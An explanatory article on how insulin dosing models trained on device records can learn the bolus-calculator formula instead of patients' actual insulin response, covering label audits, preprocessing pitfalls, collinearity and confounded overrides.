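# When a clinical dosing model learns the dosing formula instead of the patient's response

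## How a dosing formula gets into the training data

Type 1 diabetes is a chronic disease in which the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease have to take insulin by injection or through a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high (above 180 mg/dL), which over time damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. Too much pushes glucose below 70 mg/dL, and a severe low can cause seizure, coma or death.

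Insulin treatment has two parts. Basal insulin is a background supply that holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. Boluses are single doses of fast-acting insulin, taken before eating (a meal bolus) or when glucose is too high (a correction bolus). Many people also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that gives a reading every one to five minutes, and pumps and smart pens log the size and time of each dose. The result is a long record of glucose, meals and insulin that could be used to train a model to learn how a given person responds to a given dose. The doses in this record are a problem for such a model because patients learn to calculate their boluses with a fixed formula, either by hand or with a bolus calculator, which is software often built into the pump.

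### The formula

Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, give the standard version:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The sensitivity factor is how much one unit should lower glucose, in mg/dL. Insulin on board is insulin from earlier boluses that is still acting, and subtracting it keeps doses from accumulating.

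Take a patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 12 g per unit, a sensitivity factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 110 mg/dL. Glucose is now 180, the meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate, and 1 unit is still on board. The calculator recommends

60/12 + (180 − 110)/50 − 1 = 5 + 1.4 − 1 = 5.4 units.

This calculation uses a clinician's estimates of how the patient responds to insulin (the ratio and the sensitivity factor) and includes no observation of the actual response. The estimates start from rules of thumb based on things like age and body weight. The clinician adjusts them at routine visits, while the patient's real sensitivity shifts with the time of day, exercise, illness and stress. A model that reproduces the formula also reproduces any flaws in it. Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020), in *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using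 Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that nobody had proved the formula optimal in any sense. They searched for better dosing rules in simulation, for three virtual adults on a fixed meal plan. For two of the three, the new rule cut the share of glucose readings below 70 from 7 or 8% to zero.

"The formula" is also a simplification. Logé and colleagues' own version leaves out insulin on board and corrects only when glucose is above target, so it would give the patient above 6.4 units. Commercial pumps differ too. Buchanan, Zabinsky and Ferrara-Cook (2021), in *Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations*, entered identical settings into three pumps and worked out each manufacturer's formula from the doses that came back. With no insulin on board the three agreed. With some on board they could differ as much as tenfold. Applying their three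 formulas to the patient above, with the same 60 g meal and 1 unit on board, gives these doses in units:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Standard formula | Omnipod UST 400 | MiniMed 670G | t:slim X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 130 | 4.4 | 4.4 or 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 4.0 | 4.0 or 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 3.6 or 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The lower Omnipod figure applies if the unit on board came from a correction, and the higher one applies if it came from a meal. The t:slim figure at 90 assumes the user accepts the pump's offer to reduce the dose. The pumps also calculate insulin on board differently. Two hours after an identical 4-unit bolus, the Omnipod counted 1.35 units as still active and the t:slim counted 0.97.

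Buchanan and colleagues tested the pumps in manual mode, entering glucose and carbohydrate by hand. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm adjusts the pump from the glucose readings. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026) notes that current standards make this the preferred approach for people who can use it safely. However, according to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, every current system except the iLet still needs the user to enter carbohydrate so that it can compute the meal dose. Systems also differ in how they count insulin on board. Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024), in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, explain that the Omnipod 5 counts all the insulin it delivers, while the MiniMed 780G counts boluses but not basal insulin. Some calculators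 for people on injections also use the glucose trend, as does the iBolus app, which participants used in the trial *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*. Anyone checking whether a model has copied the formula therefore first has to establish which formula each device uses.

### Why a low error cannot settle the matter

A dose model takes the patient's state and a desired result, and outputs a dose. One way to train it on ordinary records is to supply the carbohydrate, the glucose at the time of the dose, the insulin on board, and the glucose the patient later reached, which stands in for the target glucose. The label is the recorded dose that was actually delivered. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model is meant to learn how this patient's later glucose depends on the dose.

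Suppose the patient above always takes the dose the calculator recommends, but the calculator assumes one unit covers 12 g of carbohydrate when it really covers 10 g. The 60 g meal then needs 6 units instead of 5, so the recommended 5.4 units are one unit too few, and glucose settles at 160 instead of 110. Two different rules fit this record exactly. One describes the patient's response, giving 5.4 units for a result of 160 and 6.4 units for a result of 110. The other copies the calculator and gives 5.4 units whatever result the user wants. The usual check is to measure the error on held-out data, which are records kept back from training. If these records come from the same patient and the same pump, both rules have an error of zero.

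A model trained on real records is more likely to learn the calculator's rule than one based on the patient's response, because the calculator's rule fits the recorded doses to the decimal. A rule based on the response can fit them only roughly, since later glucose also depends on exercise, stress and miscounted carbohydrate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that models generally tend to rely on unintended features when the intended ones are noisier.

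Later work still cites the account of this problem that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their toy example is a small neural network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. To find out which of these three rules a network has learned, researchers need to test it on pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

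A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well on the available data but is not the relationship the model was meant to learn. It fails when the circumstances behind the data change. For a dose model, the change might be a new brand of pump, a corrected carbohydrate ratio, or a user who asks for a different target. More data of the same kind would not help. Geirhos and colleagues warned that shortcuts persist in very large datasets. A million more boluses from the same calculator, all accepted as recommended, would leave the two dose rules just as hard to tell apart.

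*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that validation and test data often share the misleading correlations of the training data, so models that rely on them can keep scoring well through model selection. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, apply the argument to hospitals. Medical records reflect both the patient's condition and what clinicians already thought about it, through the tests they ordered and the treatments they started. Nothing in training that only minimises error favours one over the other. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to published results for models that used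 the full record.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions, a policy is any rule that turns a state into an action. The behaviour policy is the rule or habit that a person or device used to choose the actions in the data, and it is the source of the problem here. It consists of the bolus calculator and whatever the patient does with its recommendations, plus the control algorithm in automated systems.

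### Three failures that are easy to confuse

The behaviour policy can cause an insulin model to fail in more than one way, and evidence of one kind of failure is not evidence of another.

A dose model can copy the formula, as in the example of the wrong carbohydrate ratio. This failure threatens patients most directly, because the model's output is itself a dose. It also has the least evidence. Researchers raised it as a risk in 2021 for dose models trained on OhioT1DM, a public dataset of people with type 1 diabetes, but the failures researchers have measured since then concern other kinds of model.

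Most of those measurements come from forecasters, which predict future glucose from past glucose, insulin and meals. A forecaster can fail to separate the effects of insulin and food because the formula sets the dose in proportion to the carbohydrate. With a ratio of 12 g per unit, a 24 g snack comes with 2 units and a 60 g meal with 5. If the settings are right, 12 g of carbohydrate eventually raises glucose by 50 mg/dL and the unit taken with it lowers glucose by the same amount, so the net change is zero. A model would also predict zero net change if neither had any effect, or if insulin raised glucose and carbohydrate lowered it by equal amounts. This problem is called collinearity, and it occurs when two inputs move together so closely that their separate effects can't be estimated from the data. Correction doses, and the different speeds at which food and insulin act, make the effects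 somewhat easier to separate.

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster that did this. The researchers trained two neural networks on the records of one OhioT1DM patient. The networks differed only in an extra layer that processed insulin and carbohydrate in line with known physiology. Their typical errors at 30 minutes were almost equal, 21.43 mg/dL without the layer and 21.67 with it. But the network without the layer, though slightly more accurate, predicted higher glucose when insulin was higher. When the researchers used each network to suggest correction boluses in simulated replays of five after-meal periods, this network never suggested any, though glucose was above range 39% of the time. One patient and five meals make a small sample, but they show that a network can predict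 glucose accurately and still get the effect of insulin wrong.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, found the same reversal on a larger scale, using 100 virtual patients with a simulated automated system controlling their basal insulin. When they changed the basal insulin, six of the seven forecasting models predicted the wrong direction of glucose change four hours ahead in more than 90% of cases. The likely cause differs a little from the meal tie, because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so in the data more insulin precedes higher glucose. Most of the models did better with boluses, and the best predicted the right direction in about 86% of cases. These results all come from simulation, and Namazi and Shakeri say that their correlations do not establish a unique cause.

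In the remaining, simpler failure, a forecaster ignores insulin and meals and extends the recent glucose trend. *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables* (2023) explains that boluses and meals are rare and their effects pass, so a model that disregards them is still accurate at most moments, though not in the hours after a meal, when glucose swings most. DLinear, the seventh forecaster in Namazi and Shakeri's comparison, processes each input separately, so its glucose forecast cannot depend on insulin. In a cohort of teenagers and adults, its 60-minute error was still close to the best model's, at 23.1 mg/dL against 22.0, while repeating the last reading gave an error of 27.9. Among children aged 6 to 13, the gap between DLinear and the best model was wider, at 35.0 against 30.7.

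On a large recent dataset, *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026) found that models able to combine several inputs became meaningfully more accurate when given insulin and carbohydrate data, while ridge regression, a simple linear method, barely improved. This is good evidence against the claim that forecasters in general ignore these inputs. It is weaker evidence that they use them correctly, because a model can also gain accuracy from the correlation Namazi and Shakeri describe, in which insulin is a sign that glucose is about to rise.

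### Shortcut, leakage and defining input

Data leakage is different from a shortcut. It means that a model had information in training or testing that nobody would have at the time of prediction. For example, a model meant to predict at admission should not have access to the length of the hospital stay. Leakage can inflate scores a great deal. *LeakBench* (2026) reports that one measure of how well a model picks out rare events, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.242 to 0.444 when leaking variables were added to those available at admission. The remedy is to freeze the data as they stood at the time of prediction.

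A defining input is an input that somebody used to compute the label. Carbohydrate, current glucose and insulin on board are defining inputs of a recorded dose whenever the patient followed the calculator. They are not leakage, because all three are available before the dose, so freezing the data would not remove them. The same can happen with diagnoses, when a rule uses laboratory values to assign the label "sepsis" and a model then receives those values as inputs. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish leakage, which is a matter of timing, from inputs or labels shaped by clinical judgement, which can be a problem even when every timestamp is correct.

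The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), on predicting the outcomes of UK employment tribunals, applies both "leakage" and "shortcut" to the same 200 three-word phrases that give away the result. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The choice of definition has practical consequences for dosing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut as reliance on features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the water behind a bird. A dose model that copies the calculator would not meet that definition, because carbohydrate and glucose are highly relevant to the right dose. Geirhos and colleagues' definition fits better, since it concerns the rule that the model has learned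 and not just the features it uses. It also implies that deleting the suspicious inputs would not fix the problem, because this would remove the information that any sensible dose depends on along with the formula.

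## Finding out how the recorded doses were set

Somebody should audit a dose model's labels before the model is trained or tested. The audit should establish which formula or protocol produced the recorded doses, which of its inputs and settings the model also receives, how often people overrode the formula or protocol, and which preprocessing steps used its records. This requires only the device logs and a careful reading of the code that turned them into training examples, with no machine learning.

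Beauchamp, Bunescu and colleagues (2021) pointed out the risk of copying in *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*. They trained neural networks on data from the 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset to recommend a bolus that would bring glucose to a chosen level 30 to 90 minutes later. They preferred real records because they had found that patterns learned from simulated patients do not always carry over to real ones. However, a calculator had set most of the doses in the real records.

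Two of Beauchamp and colleagues' tasks matter here. In the meal-known task, the network receives the amount of carbohydrate in a meal that the person will eat 10 minutes after the bolus. In the no-meal task, no food follows, and the bolus is meant to lower high glucose. They first trained a network on all 12 people and then tuned a separate copy for each person, keeping the last 10 days of each person's roughly eight weeks of data for testing. Nobody took the recommended doses. They scored the networks only on how close each output came to the recorded dose.

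### What the calculator and the networks had in common

All 12 people wore Medtronic 530G or 630G pumps, according to Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, who used the same dataset. The pumps' bolus calculator, called the Bolus Wizard, displays a recommendation that the user can accept or override. Setting the calculator's ingredients beside the networks' inputs is the core of the audit:

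| Ingredient | Bolus Wizard | Network in the meal-known task |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate in the meal | Figure typed in by the user | The same figure |
| Current glucose | Reading typed in by the user | Sensor readings from the past six hours |
| Insulin on board | The pump's estimate | Boluses and basal insulin from the past six hours |
| Carbohydrate ratio and sensitivity factor | Stored settings | Not supplied |
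| Target | Stored range for the time of day | One glucose level at one stated time |
| Usual dose | Not used | Person's average bolus for that part of the day |

Beauchamp and colleagues warned that a network given the carbohydrate amount might reproduce the link between carbohydrate and bolus and ignore the target glucose. They gave three reasons for thinking their network did not.

Their first reason was that the networks had no access to the carbohydrate ratio, the sensitivity factor or the target range, all of which can change during the day and over time. Second, the calculator is designed to reach a fixed range, while the network has to reach a specific level at a specific time. Third, people often overrode the calculator. Beauchamp and colleagues compared the delivered boluses with the recommended ones and found a difference in about a fifth of the cases where people used the Bolus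 Wizard. They added that subjects 540 and 567 often did without it and that subject 596 never used it.

From this they concluded that the networks would have to learn how a bolus affects later glucose to fit the examples. The override count is the only measurement behind this conclusion, and it describes the data. They did not test the trained networks, for example by changing the target and recording whether the dose changed. In the same passage, they expected the networks to learn from the data any useful information that the ratio and sensitivity factor carry. That would spare doctors the work of adjusting these settings, but a network could also recover the formula this way without ever receiving the settings.

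### Which doses the override count covers

An override rate of a fifth means that about four in five of the doses people calculated with the pump were exactly what the formula recommended. An auditor would also want to know how large the overrides were, but the rate doesn't show this, since rounding 5.4 units up to 5.5 counts the same as doubling the dose. The rate also doesn't show whether people overrode meal boluses as often as corrections, because Beauchamp and colleagues counted all uses of the calculator together.

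Of the three people whom Beauchamp and colleagues named as avoiding the calculator, only subject 540 remains in the test for the meal-known task. Subject 596 took 230 boluses, but none of them counts as a meal bolus in the processed data, so this person adds nothing to the task, even in training. Subject 567 has 202 meal boluses but no recorded meals in the final 10 days, and so drops out of the test. Subject 570 drops out too, for lack of usable examples, which leaves nine people.

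A dataset can contain many independent dosing decisions that the researchers later filter out. An audit should therefore count overrides in the examples that reach the model, separately for each task and each person.

### Preprocessing that used the calculator's records

The participants logged their meals in a phone app. Their doctor had told them to take each bolus 10 minutes before eating, but many of the recorded mealtimes were earlier than the matching bolus. Beauchamp and colleagues thought people had entered the wrong mealtimes, so they corrected the meals using the pump's records. For each bolus with carbohydrate entered in the calculator, they looked for the nearest logged meal within an hour, moved it to exactly 10 minutes after the bolus, and replaced its carbohydrate with the figure from the calculator. If there was none, they added a meal.

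Using the carbohydrate amounts entered in the pump is a reasonable way to clean up unreliable diaries. It also makes carbohydrate a defining input in the strictest sense, because the network now receives the exact number the pump used to compute the dose. If a person ate 80 g but entered 60 g, the formula used 60 g and the network receives 60 g. The phone diary might have held a different figure, which would have weakened the link between recorded carbohydrate and dose.

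In a validation test on all boluses, with or without a meal, the cleaning reduced the typical error from 1.85 units to 1.30, which removes about half of the squared error. Beauchamp and colleagues took this as further evidence that the phone timestamps were unreliable. They may well be right, but the error would also fall if the new inputs simply made the formula easier to reproduce.

The same step affects which boluses enter the meal-known task, because the task includes a bolus only if a meal follows it by exactly 10 minutes. The procedure guarantees this spacing when someone typed carbohydrate into the calculator. A bolus worked out by hand could qualify only if the logged meal happened to fall 10 minutes later. The meal-known examples therefore come almost entirely from boluses for which the calculator had recommended a dose, which explains why subject 596 has no meal boluses.

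### Thirteen examples from one dose

Beauchamp and colleagues turned each bolus into up to 13 training examples, one for every five-minute step from 30 to 90 minutes. These examples all have the recorded dose as their label, but they differ in the time allowed and the glucose level the person had reached by then.

Suppose the patient from the earlier example takes 5.4 units for a 60 g meal, and glucose is 190 after 30 minutes, 210 after 60 and 185 after 90. Each reading becomes a training example with a target glucose and a time, such as 190 in 30 minutes, and 5.4 units as the dose that reaches it. A network that had correctly learned how the patient responds would output 5.4 every time, but so would a network that ignored the target and the time. The examples don't show what glucose would have been after the same meal with 4 or 7 units.

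The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn about dosing from the data. The meal-known task has 17,032 examples in which no other meal or bolus interferes, but they come from only about 1,400 separate boluses. A single recording error can also affect several examples. In a related task, where the networks recommended carbohydrate, one 90 g meal with a wrong timestamp produced 13 outliers with an average error of about 64 g.

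An earlier version of the system, from 2020, made only carbohydrate recommendations. In *A General Neural Architecture for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations*, Beauchamp, Bunescu and Marling noted that its networks tended to make very similar predictions for all the examples from one meal. Examples with the same label should get similar outputs, so this does not show that the networks ignored the target glucose level. Testing that would require keeping the meal fixed and setting the target to a level the patient did not reach.

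### What the errors suggest

Beauchamp and colleagues measured error mainly as root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the output and the recorded dose. It is in units of insulin and gives extra weight to large misses. They compared the networks with two simple guesses, the person's average bolus and the person's average bolus for that part of the day. The figures below are for their better network design, on examples with no interfering events:

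| RMSE (units) | Meal known | No meal |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average bolus | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Guessing the average for the time of day | 2.87 | 2.21 |
| Network, all time horizons | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| Network, 30 minutes | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Network, 45 minutes | 0.87 | 1.61 |
| Network, 60 minutes | 0.86 | 1.47 |
| Network, 75 minutes | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| Network, 90 minutes | 0.86 | 1.28 |

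With the meal known, the network's squared error is (0.89/3.00)², or about 9%, of the squared error from guessing the average, a reduction of about 91%. Without a meal, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 58%. These percentages are approximate because the published errors are averages over people and the two tasks cover slightly different groups.

The change in error as the horizon lengthens is more informative. The fast-acting insulin in these pumps has its strongest effect 60 to 90 minutes after the dose, so glucose at 90 minutes contains more information about how much insulin the person took than glucose at 30 minutes, which contains little. If a network works out the dose partly from the later glucose, its error should shrink as the horizon lengthens. The error falls by more than a quarter in the no-meal task, but in the meal-known task it falls by about a tenth in the first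 15 minutes and then stays flat.

Beauchamp and colleagues mentioned the general fall in error but did not compare the two tasks in this way, so the comparison is an inference from their figures. It is consistent with a network that gets most of its answer from the carbohydrate and little from the target, but it does not prove that the network works this way. Any sensible meal dose depends heavily on carbohydrate, so a low error when the meal is known is not in itself a sign of a fault. Food also raises glucose during the same 90 minutes, which makes the later reading a less reliable clue to the dose. The set of boluses also changes with the horizon, because a longer window is more likely to include another meal or bolus that rules the example out. In the no-meal test, the number of usable boluses falls from 143 at 30 minutes to 86 at 90 minutes, and those that remain may simply be easier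 to predict.

Subject 563's data, however, suggest that the glucose readings had some influence on the network's output. This person sometimes typed carbohydrate into the calculator with no logged meal nearby, and the preprocessing added the missing meals. In the meal-known task these cases produced outliers with an average error of 6.5 units. Judging by the glucose readings, Beauchamp and colleagues thought that the person had probably not eaten, or had eaten a very different amount. If the person accepted the calculator's recommendation, a network that only converted typed carbohydrate into insulin should have done well here, because the formula had used the same typed figure. But if the person overrode the calculator, such a network would have missed as well.

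The published comparison cannot settle the matter, since it includes neither the calculator's formula nor a model that receives only carbohydrate.

### Where dose models of 2025 and 2026 got their labels

More recent dose models get their training doses from several kinds of source, and some have no dose labels. Hospital models still tend to learn from what clinicians did. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a model built on the hospital records of people with type 2 diabetes, including 19,591 insulin doses from 1,275 inpatients. A panel of specialists helped to bring the system's explanations into line with medical knowledge by writing constraints for the method that generates them. These constraints do not change the doses, so explanations improved this way are not evidence that the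 dose model has learned how patients respond.

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 intensive-care patients. They used their own rule to label each decision as keeping the rate, changing it or stopping the infusion, based on the infusion rate from 5 minutes before each glucose check to 30 minutes after. They counted a shift of less than 0.25 units per hour as keeping the rate, and removed changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers. They then trained one model only to imitate the clinicians, to check that the data contain a learnable signal. Its dose changes differed from the clinicians' by 0.61 units per hour on average.

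That model's stated aim is to copy clinicians' dosing, but an auditor would still want to know how the clinicians set the doses. Frost and Harris treat the clinicians' behaviour policy as unknown and complex. The data show that staff changed the rate in standard steps. Fourteen fixed step sizes, from half a unit to 5 units per hour up or down, reproduce nearly all the variation in the recorded changes. Either a written hospital protocol or a habit of choosing round numbers would produce this pattern.

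Records can also contain doses from an earlier AI system. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared such a system with senior physicians in a randomised trial of 149 adults at three Chinese hospitals. Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. It did no worse than the senior physicians at keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, so the high adoption rate may have been good for the patients. But anyone who later trains a model on these patients' doses will mostly be training it on the earlier system's output. He and colleagues report that one of the three hospitals, Zhongshan in Shanghai, has used a version with explanations since December 2022. Records from such a hospital need a field that shows which doses the software recommended.

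Language models have also been trained to imitate doses. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) first trained a controller by reinforcement learning on simulated patients, rewarding good glucose levels and imposing a very large penalty for dangerously low ones. Software then turned each situation into a text prompt and each of the controller's doses into a text answer, and Sarkar fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to produce the answers. The labels did not come from a bolus calculator, but the language models still learned to match the controller's doses. They also explain each dose in plain language, but Sarkar does not treat these explanations as evidence of safety and uses fixed rules to check every dose before it reaches the pump.

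This audit is easier than one of pump records because the program that produced the labels still exists. A researcher can run the controller on any situation, including ones absent from the training data, and see what it does.

Other projects deliberately train a model to copy a known rule first. *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) trained a network to reproduce clinical guidelines for choosing among 38 drug therapies, then adjusted it with patient records and outcomes. Because the developers know the rule exactly, they can identify each recommendation that departs from it and check whether the records support the change.

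Models that learn from a reward have no dose label to copy, but their designers still have to decide how simulated glucose responds to insulin. Taku and colleagues worked with the same 12 people as Beauchamp and colleagues and rewarded their model for keeping glucose in range in a simulation. They adjusted the simulation's insulin sensitivity and decay parameters until the results looked realistic. An audit of such a model has to cover those parameters because they determine which doses are rewarded.

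*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends boluses and snacks. Instead of a simulator, it uses a forecaster called GLIMMER, trained separately on each of 25 people's records. The best version kept predicted glucose in range 85% of the time, and its recommendations were similar to what the patients had actually done, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The paper presents this similarity as a sign that the advice is realistic, but a model that had mainly learned the patients' habits would also score well. The 85% figure also depends on the accuracy of the forecaster, which learned from recorded insulin and carbohydrate. Namazi and Shakeri tested a group of forecasters that included a version of GLIMMER, and most of them got the direction of basal insulin's effect wrong.

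The dosing formula can affect a method through its training data even if the method never fits a dose. In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict glucose and then searched for the dose with the best predicted result. In their simulations, they used the standard calculator formula to set every meal bolus during the first two days, and the model first learned from those data.

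Filtering the records can tie the bolus even more closely to carbohydrate. In *DAGs and GRaSP Causal Inference Algorithms Combined*, Contreras-Jiménez, Olivares-Rojas and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the causal effect of a bolus on glucose two hours later, using records from 25 people. They deleted every record with no bolus or no carbohydrate, which removed corrections taken without food and meals eaten without insulin. They report that the bolus lowers glucose in their adjusted model, but the estimate printed with one of their robustness checks is slightly positive. They describe their results as plausible hypotheses rather than confirmed effects.

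The doses used for scoring need to be checked as carefully as the doses used for training. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025), two senior endocrinologists supplied reference doses for a small set of patients. In the hospital's own test data, the model's hourly doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. Scoring against the endocrinologists' doses avoids rewarding the model for matching the recorded ones. But the endocrinologists had seen the recorded doses and the glucose levels that followed, so their reference doses were not independent of the record. Those doses are also still expert opinion about what would have worked better.

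A simulator can provide a reference that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Namazi and Shakeri used each forecaster to choose among scaled versions of a simulated patient's insulin plan, from no insulin to four times the actual amount, then compared its choice with the best option in the simulator. Keeping the actual plan counts as correct only when no other option would have done better.

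## Whether the data vary enough to teach anything else

An audit shows how people and pumps set the recorded doses. The next step is to check whether those doses varied enough to show how insulin affects this patient's glucose. If they did not, no training method can recover the patient's response, however large the network or long the record.

### Two opposite answers that fit equally well

Consider only meals eaten with glucose at target and no insulin on board. With a carbohydrate ratio of 12 g per unit, the formula shrinks to B = C/12, where B is the bolus in units and C the carbohydrate in grams. Suppose glucose then changes over the next few hours according to

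glucose change = aC − sB + noise

Here a is how much one gram of carbohydrate raises glucose and s is how much one unit of insulin lowers it. The noise covers exercise, stress, miscounted carbohydrate and everything else. Putting C/12 in place of B gives

glucose change = (a − s/12)C + noise

The records can be used to estimate the number in brackets, but not a and s separately. With a = 4 and s = 50, the number is −0.17, so the model predicts that a 60 g meal with its 5 units of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL. With a = −1 and s = −10, which would mean that food lowers glucose and insulin raises it, the number is also −0.17, so the predictions are the same for every meal in the record. The predictions differ only for doses the formula would not have given. For 60 g and 6 units, the first pair of values predicts a fall of 60 mg/dL and the second predicts no change.

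Engineers working on automated insulin delivery encountered this problem long ago. Lee and Bequette reported in *Human-Friendly and Control-Relevant Modeling for a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* that models fitted to ordinary records often predicted that insulin would raise glucose, because people take insulin boluses at or near the time they eat.

Correction doses make the dose vary for the same amount of carbohydrate, but only with the starting glucose. A 60 g meal gets 5 units at a glucose of 110 and 6.4 units at 180. The starting glucose also affects later glucose, since a high reading may already be falling, or still rising after an earlier snack. A model that accounts for this has to estimate the effects of carbohydrate, starting glucose and dose, and the dose is still an exact combination of the other two. Adjusting the dose for insulin on board creates the same problem. A model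 can learn the dose's effect only if the dose varies enough among boluses that match on everything else the model has to account for.

### How much variation is enough

For the simple case, where only carbohydrate has to match, the precision of the estimate follows from a standard formula:

standard error of s = noise / √(n × variance of B given C)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, n is the number of boluses, and the variance of B given C is how much the dose varies among meals with the same carbohydrate. The table assumes noise of 40 mg/dL and 200 boluses, with one source of variation at a time:

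| Why the dose varies for the same carbohydrate | Variance (units²) | Standard error of s (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| The pump rounds to 0.1 unit | 0.0008 | 98 |
| People override a fifth of doses by 0.1 unit, up or down | 0.002 | 63 |
| People override a fifth of doses by 1 unit, up or down | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| The ratio changes from 12 to 10 halfway through (60 g meals) | 0.25 | 5.7 |

If the true value is 50, a standard error of 98 is too large to show even whether insulin raises or lowers glucose. Reducing the standard error to 6.3 by collecting more rounded doses would take 48,000 boluses, or about 44 years at three a day. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by exactly the same amount. The rounding also depends on the carbohydrate, since 62 g always gives 5.2 units, so a neural network that lets the effect per gram vary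 with the amount eaten would learn nothing about insulin from the rounding.

The two override rows have the same override rate, but their standard errors differ tenfold. So we can't tell how much Beauchamp and colleagues' networks could have learned from the override rate alone, which they found to be about a fifth.

The n in the formula counts separate boluses, not the 13 training examples made from each. At the 30-minute horizon, Beauchamp and colleagues' meal-known task has 856 training boluses from 11 people, or about 80 per person. Even with random overrides of a full unit, 80 boluses give a standard error of about 10. Beauchamp and colleagues trained on everyone first, which increases n, but the extra boluses help only to the extent that people respond alike.

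Noise matters as much as variation in the dose. In *Identification of Empirical Dynamic Models From Type 1 Diabetes Subject Data*, presented at a 2008 control conference, Finan, Palerm and colleagues compared models that predicted glucose from past glucose alone with models that also used insulin and meals. On the records of two people going about their normal lives, the extra inputs did not significantly improve the predictions. The researchers then fed the same insulin and meals into a simulator, which produced glucose traces free of exercise and stress. On these traces, the extra inputs raised the score for hour-ahead predictions by about 6 percentage points on average. The doses were tied as closely to the meals in both cases, so the difference is probably due to everything else that affects a real person's glucose.

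### When overrides mislead

The calculations so far assume that people override at random. They usually have a reason, and the reason often affects glucose too.

Suppose people take 1 unit less than recommended before exercise, and the exercise lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL. The smaller dose leaves glucose 50 higher than the full dose would, so glucose ends up 10 lower than after a similar meal with the full dose and no exercise. A model fitted without a record of the exercise would estimate that each unit of insulin raises glucose by 10. More data would make this wrong estimate more precise. If a fifth of boluses follow the pattern, the standard error falls from about 7 with 200 boluses to about 2.2 with 2,000.

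The error is less obvious when doses depart from the formula for a mixture of reasons. Suppose 20 of the 200 boluses are reduced by 1 unit before exercise, and another 20 are changed arbitrarily by 1 unit, half up and half down. Without a record of exercise, the estimate of s comes out near 22 instead of 50, which has the right sign and might be mistaken for insulin resistance. With exercise recorded, the estimate centres on 50, with a standard error of about 9. That precision comes entirely from the 20 arbitrary changes, because always taking 1 unit less before exercise is another fixed rule.

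Hilligoss and Qu (2026), in *Causal mediation pathways in continuous postprandial glucose monitoring*, tried to separate the two effects in the same OhioT1DM data. Their method works only if the dose is as good as random among meals with the same carbohydrate content and similar data from the two hours before. Those data include heart rate and step counts, but they can't include a run the person plans to take after eating.

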